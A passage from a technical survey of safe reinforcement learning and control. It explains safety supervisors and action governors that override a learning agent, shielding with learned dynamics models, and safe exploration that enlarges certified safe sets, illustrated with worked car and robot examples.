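*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) bounds both errors by proving that the network's value is within some $\epsilon$ of the true one. States that the network places more than $\epsilon$ on the safe side are certainly feasible, and those it places more than $\epsilon$ on the other side are certainly doomed. With a bound of 2 metres, a predicted margin of 3 metres means that the car's state is feasible, but with a predicted margin of 1 metre the state could be doomed. A supervisor has to treat the undecided states as doomed, but the designers know how much freedom this could take from the agent.

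## When the agent's action is overridden

To keep a system safe with a certified set and a backup controller, a supervisor has to decide at every moment while the agent runs whether to apply the proposed action and, if not, what to apply instead. Fisac and colleagues want this supervisor to keep the system safe with high probability, work with any learning algorithm, interfere only when it must, and return control as soon as possible. These aims conflict if the model may be wrong, because a supervisor that waits until the last moment to intervene has no margin for error.

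### Free inside, backup at the edge

In continuous time, their rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{agent}}(x) & \text{if } V(x) > 0, \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the safety value function, which is positive inside the feasible safe set and zero on its boundary. They call this kind of rule *least restrictive*. For the car, $V = p - v^2/8$ and the backup action is full braking.

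The rule works because the car moves continuously, so it can leave the set only through its boundary. At the boundary, the supervisor applies the backup action, which keeps $V$ from falling under every disturbance the model allows. The guarantee holds for any agent, even an untrained neural network that changes with every update.

Suppose the car's real braking deceleration is 6 metres per second squared, and the agent tries to accelerate at 2 all the way to the wall. At the boundary, full braking raises $V$ by $v/2$ per second, so $V$ becomes positive and the agent regains control at once. Its acceleration then lowers $V$ by $1.5v$ per second, and the supervisor brakes again. The car brakes three quarters of the time, in very short bursts, and its average deceleration is 4, the amount needed to follow the boundary.

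No real brake can switch that fast. If the supervisor reacts 0.1 seconds late at 20 metres per second, the accelerating car loses 3 metres of margin before it brakes. Designers can allow for this by switching when $V$ reaches a positive value $\alpha$ instead of zero, since the smaller set $V \ge \alpha$ is also invariant.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, 2022) uses the same kind of switch for systems too complex to compute an exact safe set. A corrective controller takes over near the boundary of an estimated safe region.

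### Looking one step ahead

A digital controller usually holds each action for a fixed time, so the state may be well past the boundary by the next check. Suppose the supervisor checks the car every half second. At 62 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, $V$ is 12 metres, so the rule above lets the agent accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Half a second later, the car is 51.75 metres from the wall and moving at 21 metres per second. With the weakest brake it needs 55.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at 5.2 metres per second.

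The supervisor therefore has to test the action as well as the state. It accepts an action $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\hat f(x,u) \subseteq S,$$

so that every next state the model allows lies in the feasible safe set $S$. At 62 metres and 20 metres per second, it refuses the acceleration. Coasting passes the test because it takes the car to 52 metres at the same speed, and 50 metres are enough to stop.

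If the state is in $S$, the return condition guarantees that at least one action passes at this check and at every later one. For this, $S$ has to meet the return condition for actions held over a whole step. The car's set meets it because half a second of full braking with the weakest brake leaves $V$ unchanged.

### Replacing the action or correcting it

When an action fails the test, the supervisor can apply the backup action, or it can look for the closest action that passes:

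$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x,u) \subseteq S.$$

Predictive filters and barrier programs also make the smallest correction, but they use different tests.

In the example, accelerating at $\alpha$ for half a second takes the car to $52 - \alpha/8$ metres and $20 + \alpha/2$ metres per second. This state is in the set if $\alpha^2 + 84\alpha \le 64$, so the smallest correction is to accelerate at about 0.755 instead of 2. Full replacement would mean braking as hard as possible, although gentle acceleration was safe.

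The table shows what happens if the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 at every step and the real brake is 6.

| Time | Full replacement | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | brake 100% | accelerate at 0.76 |
| 0.5 s | accelerate at 2 | brake 100% |
| 1.0 s | brake 100% | brake 44% |
| 1.5 s | brake 100% | brake 75% |
| 2.0 s | accelerate at 2 | brake 57% |

Full replacement makes the ride rough because the car alternates between full braking and full acceleration. With the smallest correction, the pedal starts to settle around two thirds. However, this correction is the smallest possible only for a single step. Over these five steps, the differences between the proposed and the applied acceleration add up to 26 metres per second squared with the smallest correction and 24 with full replacement. The smallest correction let the car accelerate at first, which left less margin for later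 steps.

The smallest correction is also riskier if the model is wrong, because it can take the car to the boundary. Suppose the brake has worn down to 3.5, which is outside the assumed range. After the acceleration of 0.755, the car has no margin left, and it hits the wall at 7.2 metres per second even though the supervisor brakes fully from then on. With full replacement, the car slows to 6 metres per second before the agent can accelerate again, and it hits the wall at 1.3 metres per second.

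For this reason, Fisac and colleagues apply the full backup action. They note that a smaller correction would be enough in principle, but the backup action gives the greatest predicted increase in $V$, which helps when the model may be wrong. They also let the supervisor intervene earlier when confidence in the model falls. Designers who prefer the smallest correction can instead require the next state to keep a minimum margin. With the worn brake and a minimum margin of 8 metres, the car would have stopped just before the wall, but the supervisor would have had to start braking sooner.

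### Action governors

An *action governor* is a supervisor that makes the smallest necessary correction to the controller's action. It sits between the controller and the machine, whereas the older *reference governor* sits in front of the controller and adjusts its target. Engineers can therefore change the controller, or let it learn, without redesigning the action governor.

*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the requirements on the set. Its governor has a simple backup policy that steers towards a target, and its set contains state-target pairs. From every pair in the set, the backup policy must satisfy the constraints forever and eventually return to the set, but it may leave the set in between. Li and colleagues call this property *returnability*.

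Returnability rules out the earlier example in which full braking parked the car outside the declared set and the agent never regained control.

The governor works as follows:

1. It looks for the action closest to the agent's that satisfies the present constraints and leads into the set under every allowed disturbance.
2. If there is none, it applies the backup policy. It chooses the target for which the backup action is closest to the agent's, as long as the state and the target together are in the set.
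3. If no target qualifies, because the state is temporarily outside the set, it keeps the previous target.

The system is safe if the governor finds an action in the first step at the start, because any such action leads to a state from which the backup policy can satisfy the constraints forever. After that, the governor changes the target only if the new pair has the same guarantee. Li and colleagues also prove that one of the two searches will eventually succeed again. The agent therefore keeps some influence, though it may be limited to affecting which target the backup policy uses.

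In the simulation, a controller learned to stabilise a system with two state components and an unknown disturbance. Its average cost fell during learning, and it never violated the limits on position, velocity and force. A separate comparison of runs with and without the governor is harder to interpret. The runs start at position 14 and velocity 6. Under the printed equations, even the strongest allowed force leaves the position at almost 21 two steps later, past the limit of 20, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong.

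Testing every possible next state would take too long, but checking a few is often enough. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that switch between several linear models with uncertain parameters. If the set is convex, the governor only has to check the extreme parameter values. For the car, these are braking decelerations of 4 and 8.

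Checking only the extremes can fail if the set has a gap. Suppose the car must stay off the railway crossing between 40 and 45 metres, and the supervisor checks it every two seconds. The car brakes fully from 72 metres at 20 metres per second. With a brake of 4, it reaches 40 metres at 12 metres per second, and with a brake of 8, it reaches 48 metres at 4 metres per second. Both states are in the feasible safe set, but a brake of 6 leaves the car at 44 metres, on the crossing. The robust governor avoids this error by dividing the set into convex pieces and requiring all possible next states to lie in the same piece. It is therefore more cautious, and also rejects some actions whose possible outcomes are all safe but lie in different pieces.

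### Checking the way back with a learned model

The one-step test gives the agent little freedom if the designers can only certify a small set. As with the implicit safe sets described earlier, the supervisor can then check whether the backup controller would return the system to that set. *Recovery-based shielding* does this for initially unknown dynamics, which it learns from the data that the agent collects (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*). At each step, the shield predicts the states that would follow from the agent's action and then up to $N$ steps of a linear backup controller. It approximates the uncertainty about each predicted state by a Gaussian and draws an ellipsoid around the mean. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe state set and the last one lies in the small certified set, the shield applies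 the agent's action. Otherwise it applies the backup action instead (full replacement).

Each check has a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ for the probability that the recovery fails, and these tolerances add up over a run. With $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, a run is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 90%. The ellipsoids come from formulas, so a smaller tolerance takes no extra computation. Checking by simulation instead would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries at every step to establish the same tolerance with 99% confidence.

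The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated and the Gaussian approximation is accurate. The ellipsoids also seem too small for the stated tolerance. Their width ensures that the state crosses any one linear limit at any one predicted step with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, but a recovery can violate any of several limits at any of its steps, so its total probability of failure may be larger. Finally, the designers need considerable prior knowledge to supply a backup controller and an invariant set for a system whose dynamics they do not know.

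Goodall tested the shield in ten simulated environments, with five runs in each. The table gives the mean return at the end of training for four of these environments, with the measured probability of safety in brackets. DMPS is another shielding method that uses the exact dynamics. PPO-Lag, like CPO, limits an expected cost.

| Environment | Recovery-based shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
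| Cart with pole, target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopping robot | 1000 (1.000) | 1000 (1.000) | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten environments. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest return in five environments and tied for the highest in two more. The amount of return it gave up for safety varied widely. On the cart, its return was less than a fifth of PPO-Lag's, while on the mountain car its return was the highest.

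Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The algorithm also starts from random experience, which someone would have to collect safely on a real machine.

The shield overrode the agent at every step on the hopping robot, so the robot's perfect safety record and full bonus for staying upright reflect only the backup controller. Goodall concludes that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the certified set. A report on a safety filter should therefore include how often the filter intervened as well as how many violations occurred.

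### What the agent learns from an override

After an override, the result the agent observes comes from an action it did not choose. Suppose the reward for each step is the car's speed at the end of that step. The agent proposes an acceleration of 2, the governor applies 0.755, and the car reaches 20.38 metres per second. What the agent learns depends on whether the algorithm records the proposed acceleration or the applied one.

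If the algorithm records the proposed action, the supervisor becomes part of the environment. Li and colleagues do this deliberately in their simulation, where the learner fits one model to the machine and the governor together. But an agent that learns this way receives the same reward for proposing 2 as for proposing 0.755. Because the reward doesn't favor the safe proposal, the agent may come to rely on the supervisor.

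If the algorithm records the applied action, the data describe the machine correctly. Goodall stores the applied action and fits the Gaussian processes to these data. However, an agent that estimates the value of each action from these data never gets a result for an acceleration of 2 in this state. If its initial estimate for that action is too high, no data will correct the estimate, and the agent may keep proposing the action.

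A penalty for overrides gives the agent a reason to change. Li and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state. It records the proposed action $u_{\text{agent}}$ with the modified reward

$$\tilde r = r(x,u) - M\,\lVert u_{\text{agent}} - u \rVert,$$

where $u$ is the applied action and $M$ is a large positive number. With $M = 10$, proposing an acceleration of 2 earns $20.38 - 12.45 = 7.93$, while proposing 0.755 earns the full 20.38. Both proposals lead to the same next state, so in principle any positive $M$ makes the safe one better. A larger $M$ makes the difference easier to detect when the agent's estimates are imprecise.

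The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so the estimated values change gradually between safe and unsafe actions. This is easier for a neural network to fit than a sudden drop. The agent also learns which actions are unsafe without violating a constraint first. A possible drawback is that an agent that explores at random will incur penalties whenever it is near the boundary, and may learn to stay away even if the best policy runs along it.

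Goodall also tested the policy without the shield after each update. In the basic cart-and-pole task, the policy reached optimal performance more than ten times faster than CPO and PPO-Lag, but it was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

The agent trained without a shield, so this does not show that it had learned to rely on one. Its policy updates used short runs simulated in the learned model, and each run ended at the first unsafe state, with no reward after that. More likely, the agent was pursuing reward, and some of the harm came too late to appear in these short runs. A direct test of reliance would train the same agent with and without a shield in its simulated runs, then compare the two policies with no shield active.

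Whatever the reason for the overrides, the agent may still need the supervisor after training. The paper on the robust governor proposes training a network to imitate the supervised agent, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step. But the network only approximates the supervised agent, so it would need its own safety check.

### Policies that never need overriding

Overrides are unnecessary if the agent can choose only among policies that are all safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter that must fly to a point and hover there. The agent picks the gains of a feedback controller from a finite table that the designers checked in advance, instead of setting the thrust and torque directly. The system needs no supervisor, and the applied action is always the one the agent chose.

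This approach places a stronger requirement on the set. If $A$ is the table of choices and $F(x,a)$ is the next state after choice $a$, then

$$F(x,a) \in S \quad \text{for all } x \in S \text{ and all } a \in A.$$

A feasible safe set needs only one suitable action in each state, but here every available choice must be safe everywhere in the set.

For the car, the agent could choose between speed limits of 50% and 75% of $\sqrt{8p}$, the highest speed that the set $p \ge v^2/8$ allows. A fixed controller would accelerate the car below the chosen limit and brake above it. The agent could switch limits at any time, because both keep the car in the same set. But at 50 metres from the wall, the car could go no faster than 15 metres per second, although 20 would be safe. The agent also couldn't decide how to slow down. A larger table of controllers would give it more freedom, but the designers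 would have more controllers to check.

Tsai and colleagues compared their trained policy with two versions that sometimes chose at random and one that always did. Each policy flew 40 runs of 10 seconds, and none violated a limit. The trained policy had a mean reward of −1873 and changed gains about 27 times per run, while the fully random one had a mean reward of −2353 and changed gains 987 times per run. Learning improved performance, but even random choices were safe in these tests. Still, 160 runs without a violation would not rule out a failure rate of almost 2%.

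The accompanying theorem does not fully establish safety either. It gives each choice of gains its own invariant set, but the agent switches between gains, and switching can be unsafe even when each controller is safe on its own. For example, suppose controller A takes the state $(y, z)$ to $(2z, 0)$, and controller B takes it to $(0, 2y)$. Either controller alone brings every state to $(0, 0)$ in two steps. But alternating between them takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, then to $(0, 4)$, then to $(8, 0)$, growing without limit.

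To rule this out, designers need a single set that every controller in the table keeps invariant, as in the car example. They can also require the agent to keep each choice for a minimum time. Tsai and colleagues include such a rule, but the random policy changed gains at almost all of its 1,000 steps, so the rule can hardly have restricted it.

The quadcopter's controllers also cancel its nonlinear dynamics exactly, which requires an accurate model. With an uncertain model, the designers would have to check every controller in the table against every model still considered possible. They might have to remove the more aggressive controllers, even if they are safe on the real quadcopter.

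## How new data enlarge the feasible safe set

Designers who guard against every possible model forbid many actions that would be safe on the real machine. They can permit some of these actions once data have ruled out the worst models. The car's agent can collect such data without risk. Suppose it brakes fully from 10 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall. Even the weakest possible brake would stop the car within 12.5 metres. The sensors measure a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, with an error of at most 1, so $b$ lies between 5 and 7. At 20 metres per second, the agent must now allow 40 metres for stopping instead of 50, though the real car needs only 33.3.

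The agent may now enter states that were previously off limits and collect data there. Those data may further reduce the model's uncertainty and allow still more states to be certified as safe. Most methods for safe exploration are based on this loop.

Additional tests help less and less. If the sensor errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower end of the interval for $b$ rises to 5.8 on average after nine tests, which corresponds to a distance of 34.5 metres. If the errors never exceed 0.5 but the designers still allow for 1, the lower end can never rise above 5.5, so the car will always keep at least 36.4 metres, however many tests it makes.

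This car does not need the loop, because $b$ is the same in every state, so a test at 10 metres per second is as informative as one at 20. If the brake's strength varied with speed, the agent would have to reach a given speed to test the brake there, and it would be allowed to do so only after the designers had certified that speed.

### From a conservative bound to Gaussian processes

Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin proposed a version of this loop in 2012. Their method started with a conservative bound on the disturbance and inferred less conservative ones from data as the system ran. In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and four colleagues objected in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* that this approach had no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise or states without data. They derived the bound from a Gaussian process instead and recomputed the safe set after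 each batch of data. The same six researchers later developed this method into the framework of Fisac and colleagues.

Akametalu and colleagues also proved that an invariant set stays invariant if the new disturbance bound lies within the old one on the set's boundary, even if the new bound is wider in the interior.

In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause modeled an unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, so that an agent could infer from the states it had visited which others were safe. The same year, Berkenkamp and colleagues learned a *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a controller brings the system to rest at a target, and enlarged it by exploring inside it. In 2017, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* extended this method to improve the policy at the same time.

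Yang and colleagues, who describe uncertain models as set-valued maps, say such methods explore larger zones than filters with fixed constraints do. But they point out that nobody had established how large a zone safe exploration can reach.

### Why growth needs a link between states

Their answer starts from a definition. A feasible zone $Z$ (a set of state-action pairs, as before) is *expandable* under an uncertain model $\hat f$ if the maximal feasible zone under $\hat f$ contains $Z$ and is larger. Yang and colleagues prove that this is the case exactly when there is a nonempty set $\Delta Z$ of pairs outside $Z$ with two properties:

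1. Every state that appears in $\Delta Z$ satisfies the constraints.
2. For every pair $(x,u)$ in $\Delta Z$, every state in $\hat f(x,u)$ appears in $Z$ or in $\Delta Z$.

If $Z$ is expandable, the pairs in the maximal zone that are missing from $Z$ form such a $\Delta Z$. Conversely, adding such a $\Delta Z$ to $Z$ gives a larger feasible zone, which the maximal zone must contain. The new pairs may depend on each other, so sometimes several can be added together even though none can be added alone.

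Suppose that $Z$ is the maximal zone under the current model, and that new data make it expandable. Then the new model must exclude a next state that the old model allowed for some pair outside $Z$. Otherwise, the same $\Delta Z$ would already have worked under the old model. Because the agent can collect data only inside $Z$, the zone can grow only if some assumption lets the agent use data from visited pairs to infer something about unvisited ones.

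For the car, the equation with a constant $b$ is such an assumption. The robot on the slope illustrates a weaker one. Suppose the slope has one more level, so that heights run from 0 (under water) to 5. The robot can rest without moving at 3 and 4, and at 5 it stays put whatever it does. Climbing from 4 takes it to 5 if its feet grip and to 3 if they slip, and it can rest at either height. The zone therefore consists of five height-action pairs: both actions at 5, both at 4, and resting at 3. It excludes climbing from 3 because the robot might slip to 2.

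The robot climbs from height 4, and its feet grip. If the designers treat each height separately, they learn nothing about height 3 from this, so the zone does not grow.

Suppose instead that the feet grip wherever the friction coefficient is at least 0.5, and that the robot measures the friction whenever it climbs. The true values at heights 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.6. The designers do not know these values, but they assume that friction changes by at most 0.2 from one height to the next. The robot first measures 0.85 at height 4. Friction at height 3 must then be at least 0.65, so climbing from there is safe. The robot climbs from height 3 and measures 0.75, which guarantees at least 0.55 at height 2. It then climbs from height 2 and measures 0.65. This guarantees only 0.45 at height 1, so the robot stops exploring.

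| Assumed limit on the change | How exploration goes | Pairs in the final zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one test certifies everything | 9 of 9 |
| 0.2 | stops after the test at height 2 | 7 of 9 |
| 0.4 | stops after the test at height 4 | 5 of 9 |

All three limits are correct, since the true change is never more than 0.1, and the robot is safe in all three cases. A limit that is too low would be dangerous. If the friction at height 1 were 0.4 and the designers assumed a limit of 0.1, they would let the robot climb from there, and it would slip into the water.

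Yang and colleagues assume *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how fast the dynamics can change:

$$\lVert f(x_1,u_1) - f(x_2,u_2)\rVert \le L\,\lVert (x_1,u_1) - (x_2,u_2)\rVert.$$

If the agent has visited one state-action pair, the next state of any pair at distance $D$ from it must lie within $LD$ of the recorded next state. Using this bound doesn't require a formula for the dynamics, but the bound gives little information about distant pairs.

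### Removing next states that cannot be true

After each round of exploration, Yang and colleagues remove possible next states from the model. For a state-action pair inside the zone, they keep only the next state the agent observed. For any other pair, they remove a next state if no function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can pass through it while staying within the uncertain model everywhere. The result is the *least uncertain model* for that zone, in which every remaining next state could still be the true one.

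The second kind of removal is hard to carry out exactly. We can keep a candidate next state only if we can also choose a next state for every other pair so that every two choices satisfy the Lipschitz inequality. If we draw each candidate as a point and connect compatible candidates, we have to find one point for each pair such that all the chosen points are connected to each other. This is the *clique problem*, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

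Yang and colleagues therefore use a simpler test. They remove a candidate if some other pair has no candidate compatible with it. They repeat this until they find nothing more to remove, because each removal can lead to others. As long as $L$ is at least the true constant, the test never removes the true next state. It may keep some candidates that the exact method would remove, which can make the zone smaller but not unsafe.

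### Where the loop stops

Their algorithm, *safe equilibrium exploration*, alternates between two steps:

$$Z_k = Z^*(\hat f_{k-1}), \qquad \hat f_k = \hat f^*(Z_k, \hat f_{k-1}; L).$$

The algorithm first uses the risky Bellman equation to compute the maximal feasible zone $Z^*$ under the current model. The agent then explores this zone, and the algorithm computes the least uncertain model $\hat f^*$ from the resulting data.

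The second step only removes next states, and less uncertainty never shrinks the maximal feasible zone, so the zone never loses a pair. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many next states to remove, so the process must end.

This process ends at what Yang and colleagues call the *equilibrium* of safe exploration, where the zone is the largest the model permits and more data from the zone can't make the model more precise. On the slope with a limit of 0.2, the equilibrium contains seven pairs. Climbing from height 1 would also be safe, but the robot can't confirm this through any action permitted inside its zone. It would need more prior knowledge, such as a smaller limit on the change in friction.

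An agent that stays inside the zone certified by its current model can get no further than the equilibrium. An agent can sometimes explore further safely. For example, the cart with the unknown wiring could test its motor with a small push, but the algorithm would never allow this because the cart's robust set contains only the centre of the track.

### A cliff at a Lipschitz constant of 2

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated systems. The first was a *double integrator*, the point mass mentioned earlier, whose velocity the agent can change by up to 2 at each step. Position had to stay between −20 and 20 and velocity between −15 and 15, all in whole numbers. The prior model allowed every grid point within a distance of 2 of the true next state, except near the origin, where it was exact. After 8 iterations, the agent had found the entire true maximal zone without any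 violations. Outside that zone, the model still allowed an average of 5.6 surplus next states per pair, so the agent did not need to know the whole system to find every safe action.

The true Lipschitz constant of this system is 1.73. With an assumed constant of 1.90, the agent still found the whole zone in 10 iterations. With 2.00, it stopped after 2 iterations and found only 1.08% of the zone.

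The grid probably contributes to this abrupt drop. For a pair one grid step from a visited pair, a constant of 1.90 limits the next state to nine grid points around the recorded next state. A constant of 2.00 adds the four points at a distance of exactly 2, for a total of thirteen, as many as the prior model allowed. But abrupt drops can also occur without a grid, because each round of exploration depends on the previous one. On the slope, a looser limit prevented the robot from certifying height 3, so it could not test the ground there.

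On the second system, the pendulum, exploration stopped after 14 iterations, and the method recovered only about 52% of the true zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium itself may be smaller than the true zone, or that the simplified removal test may have left too many next states in the model. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations. They also set separate limits on how much the next state could change with the state and with the action. Raising the limit for the state from 3 to 4 made no difference, but raising the limit for the action from 2 to 3 reduced the share recovered to 9.9%. Enlarging the region where the prior model was exact, from a radius of 3 to 4 grid steps, increased the share to 63%.

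The third system was a vehicle that drives at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The prior model was not exact anywhere. The first zone lay at the edge of the grid, where the vehicle was farthest from the obstacle and heading away from it. The zone then grew back around the obstacle and covered 95.78% of the true zone after 10 iterations. The prior model therefore does not have to be exact in any region if the system has some states that are safe even under a poor model.

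Designers rarely know the true Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until exploration gets far enough, but never below the true value. However, a constant that is too low also produces a larger zone, so designers can't tell from the zone's size whether they have lowered it too far. Yang and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the constant from existing data. Designers find the steepest change in each of many random samples of transitions, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and use the distribution's upper end as the estimate. This works only if the data include the regions where the system changes fastest. If all the data come from the present zone, they may miss steeper changes outside it, which matter most for expansion.

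### Visiting every pair from any starting state

The theory assumes that the system is deterministic and that the agent observes each next state without error, so one visit replaces a set of possible next states with a single state. With noise, each visit would only narrow the set, so the agent would need repeated visits and might never reduce it to one state.

It also assumes that an experiment can start in any state. On the slope, when the robot climbs from 4 and its feet grip, it ends up at the top and stays there, so someone has to carry it down to 3 for the next test. A car on a test track can return to its starting position, but an aircraft cannot start in a steep turn. An agent that can't be reset has to travel to each informative state along a safe path, which may not exist. Yang and colleagues note a similar problem when the maximal zone has separate parts, like the two sides of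 the railway crossing. In practice, exploration stays in the part where it began unless someone restarts it in another.

The third assumption is that the agent tries every pair in the zone before the model is updated. This is feasible for the double integrator, where a single pair makes up 0.04% of the true zone, so the zone has about 2,500 pairs. The calculations take longer, because the time for the removal step grows as $N^3M^3$ in the worst case, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $M$ is the maximum number of possible next states for each. The double integrator has 6,355 pairs with up to 13 next states each, so the bound is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Halving the grid spacing for position, velocity and action would multiply this bound by almost 33,000. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with neural networks, but they have not tested this, and the proof of steady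 growth would no longer apply.

### Systems with known equations

If the designers know the form of the equations, the agent may need far less data. The double integrator is linear, so its next state is $Ax + Bu$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$. With exact measurements, any three linearly independent state-action pairs determine both matrices, and so the next state for every other pair. The agent could then make three visits instead of about 2,500, as long as those three are safe.

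*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* analyses how to choose such tests for systems of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$. These systems have no control input, so the designers choose only where each experiment starts. They know that $A$ belongs to a given polyhedron of matrices, and the state must stay in a region $S$. After each test, they discard the matrices that do not fit the result. They then use linear programming to compute the exact set of starting points from which the next state lies in $S$ for every remaining matrix.

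In one example from the paper, both components of the state must lie between 1 and 3. The entries of $A$ are uncertain by 1 each:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \le A \le \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At first, only the starting point $(1,1)$ is known to be safe, because from any other point the largest possible entries of $A$ would take a component above 3. The test from $(1,1)$ leads to $(1,2)$, so the first row of $A$ must be $(1,0)$ and the second must be $(q, 2-q)$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1. The starting points known to be safe now fill a region of area 0.375, which is 75% of the area of the true safe region. This region includes $(2,1)$, and a test from there leads to $(2,3)$, so $q$ is 1 and the designers know the matrix exactly after two tests.

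If the designers planned all the tests in advance, they could use only $(1,1)$ and would never learn the second row. So they have to use the first result to choose the second test.

The paper proves that if safe learning is possible for a system with $n$ state components, $n$ tests are enough. The algorithm detects when safe learning is impossible. In 100 random examples with four components, the algorithm always identified the system in four tests. Using new information also reduced the total cost of the starting points to an average of −1.22, compared with −0.77 for the best plan fixed in advance.

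However, this guarantee covers only one step, so the experiment has to stop after each step. In the example, the second component grows by at least 1 at every step, so the state soon leaves $S$ from any starting point. Therefore no feasible safe set exists, even though each one-step test was safe. The paper also shows that, with no time limit, a single trajectory from a random starting point in the certified set is enough to identify $A$ if every possible matrix describes a stable system, under mild assumptions.

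Knowing the form of a nonlinear system's equations can also avoid some of the caution that a Lipschitz bound requires. Such a bound treats the system as if it could change everywhere as fast as it does at its steepest point. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, assume that the designers know which nonlinear terms occur but not their coefficients. They use the curvature of these terms to check whether a controller keeps the state in a given region. They certified invariant sets up to 4.1 times as large as those certified by a method based on Lipschitz bounds.

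For a system with $n$ state components and $N$ nonlinear terms, the method needs at least $n + N + 1$ samples that vary enough to distinguish the terms, so two components and three terms require at least six. This minimum does not depend on the size of the set to be certified. But the method works with a single batch of data, so the designers need another way to collect that batch safely.

### Constraints that loosen as data arrive

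Noise prevents designers from determining a system exactly in a few tests. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, estimate $A$ and $B$ by least squares while the system runs, with random noise added at every step. Their filter makes the smallest correction to the agent's action that keeps the predicted next state inside tightened constraints. For a constraint of the form $H_i x \le h_i$, with $H_i$ scaled to length 1, they reduce the limit $h_i$ by

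$$\frac{d\,n\,\beta_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k}} + \sqrt{\frac{2rn}{\delta}}.$$

The first term allows for errors in the estimated matrices. Here $d$ bounds the combined size of the state and the action, and $\beta_k$ is a factor that grows very slowly with the number of steps $k$. The number $\sigma_k$ measures how much the data have varied in the direction of least variation. The second term allows for the noise, whose variance is at most $r$ in every direction. The accepted probability of a violation at the next step is $\delta$.

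As data accumulate in all directions (*persistent excitation*), $\sigma_k$ grows and the first term shrinks to zero. A car cruising at constant speed does not meet this condition, because its data contain no information about the brake. Safe operation may therefore vary too little for the constraints to loosen.

As an example of how much data this takes, suppose that a system has two state components, one action, $d = 3$, $r = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose also that the designers know that the root sum of squares of the entries of $A$ and $B$ is at most 2, and that they use a standard setting for the regression. Then $\beta_k$ is about 2, and the first term is about $12/\sqrt{\sigma_k}$. If each step adds 1 to $\sigma_k$, this term takes about 15,000 steps to fall to 0.1. It starts at about 12, which is more than the whole region allows, so no action passes the check for the first few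 dozen steps.

Farokhi and colleagues suggest keeping the states and actions within small sets at first and enlarging these sets as the model improves. They also give a version that replaces $d$ with a quantity based on the current state, which requires less tightening near the origin.

The noise term is 0.89 in this example, and more data about $A$ and $B$ do not reduce it. It is almost nine times the noise's standard deviation because the formula uses only a bound on the variance. A bound that used the noise's Gaussian distribution would be about 0.27. Farokhi and colleagues reduce the noise term by also estimating the noise from data.

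The guarantee assumes that some action passes the check, and it covers only the next step. An action can pass and still lead to a state where no action passes the next check. Modares and colleagues give an example where this happens even with an exact model. Loosening the constraints allows more actions at the next step but does not make the resulting set invariant.

### Updating the set while the robot moves

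A robot that lifts an object of unknown mass needs a safety check that predicts further ahead and is fast enough to repeat after every measurement. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, describes a method that does most of the computation in advance, by training a backup policy in simulation. The policy takes both the state and the uncertain parameters as inputs. On the robot, a regression updates an estimate of the parameters and an interval of two standard deviations on either side. At each step, the computer simulates the backup policy for many values in the interval. If the robot keeps a minimum distance from obstacles in every simulation, the agent may act freely. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

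Because this checks only the current state, an update took just 0.1 to 0.25 seconds for two robot arms and a quadrotor with up to eight state components.

In one simulation, a car driving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. Its true speed was 2.0 metres per second, but the initial estimate was 1.8, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4. With the safe set for exactly 1.8, the car turned too late and hit the obstacle. With the set for the whole interval and no updates, it avoided the obstacle but turned so early that it missed the goal. Updates expanded this set, which allowed the car to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal.

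The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that had no collisions when the robots started in difficult positions and the true mass could be up to 30% below its nominal value. The comparison method used the nominal mass throughout.

| System | Nominal mass | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two joints | 85 | 99.5 |
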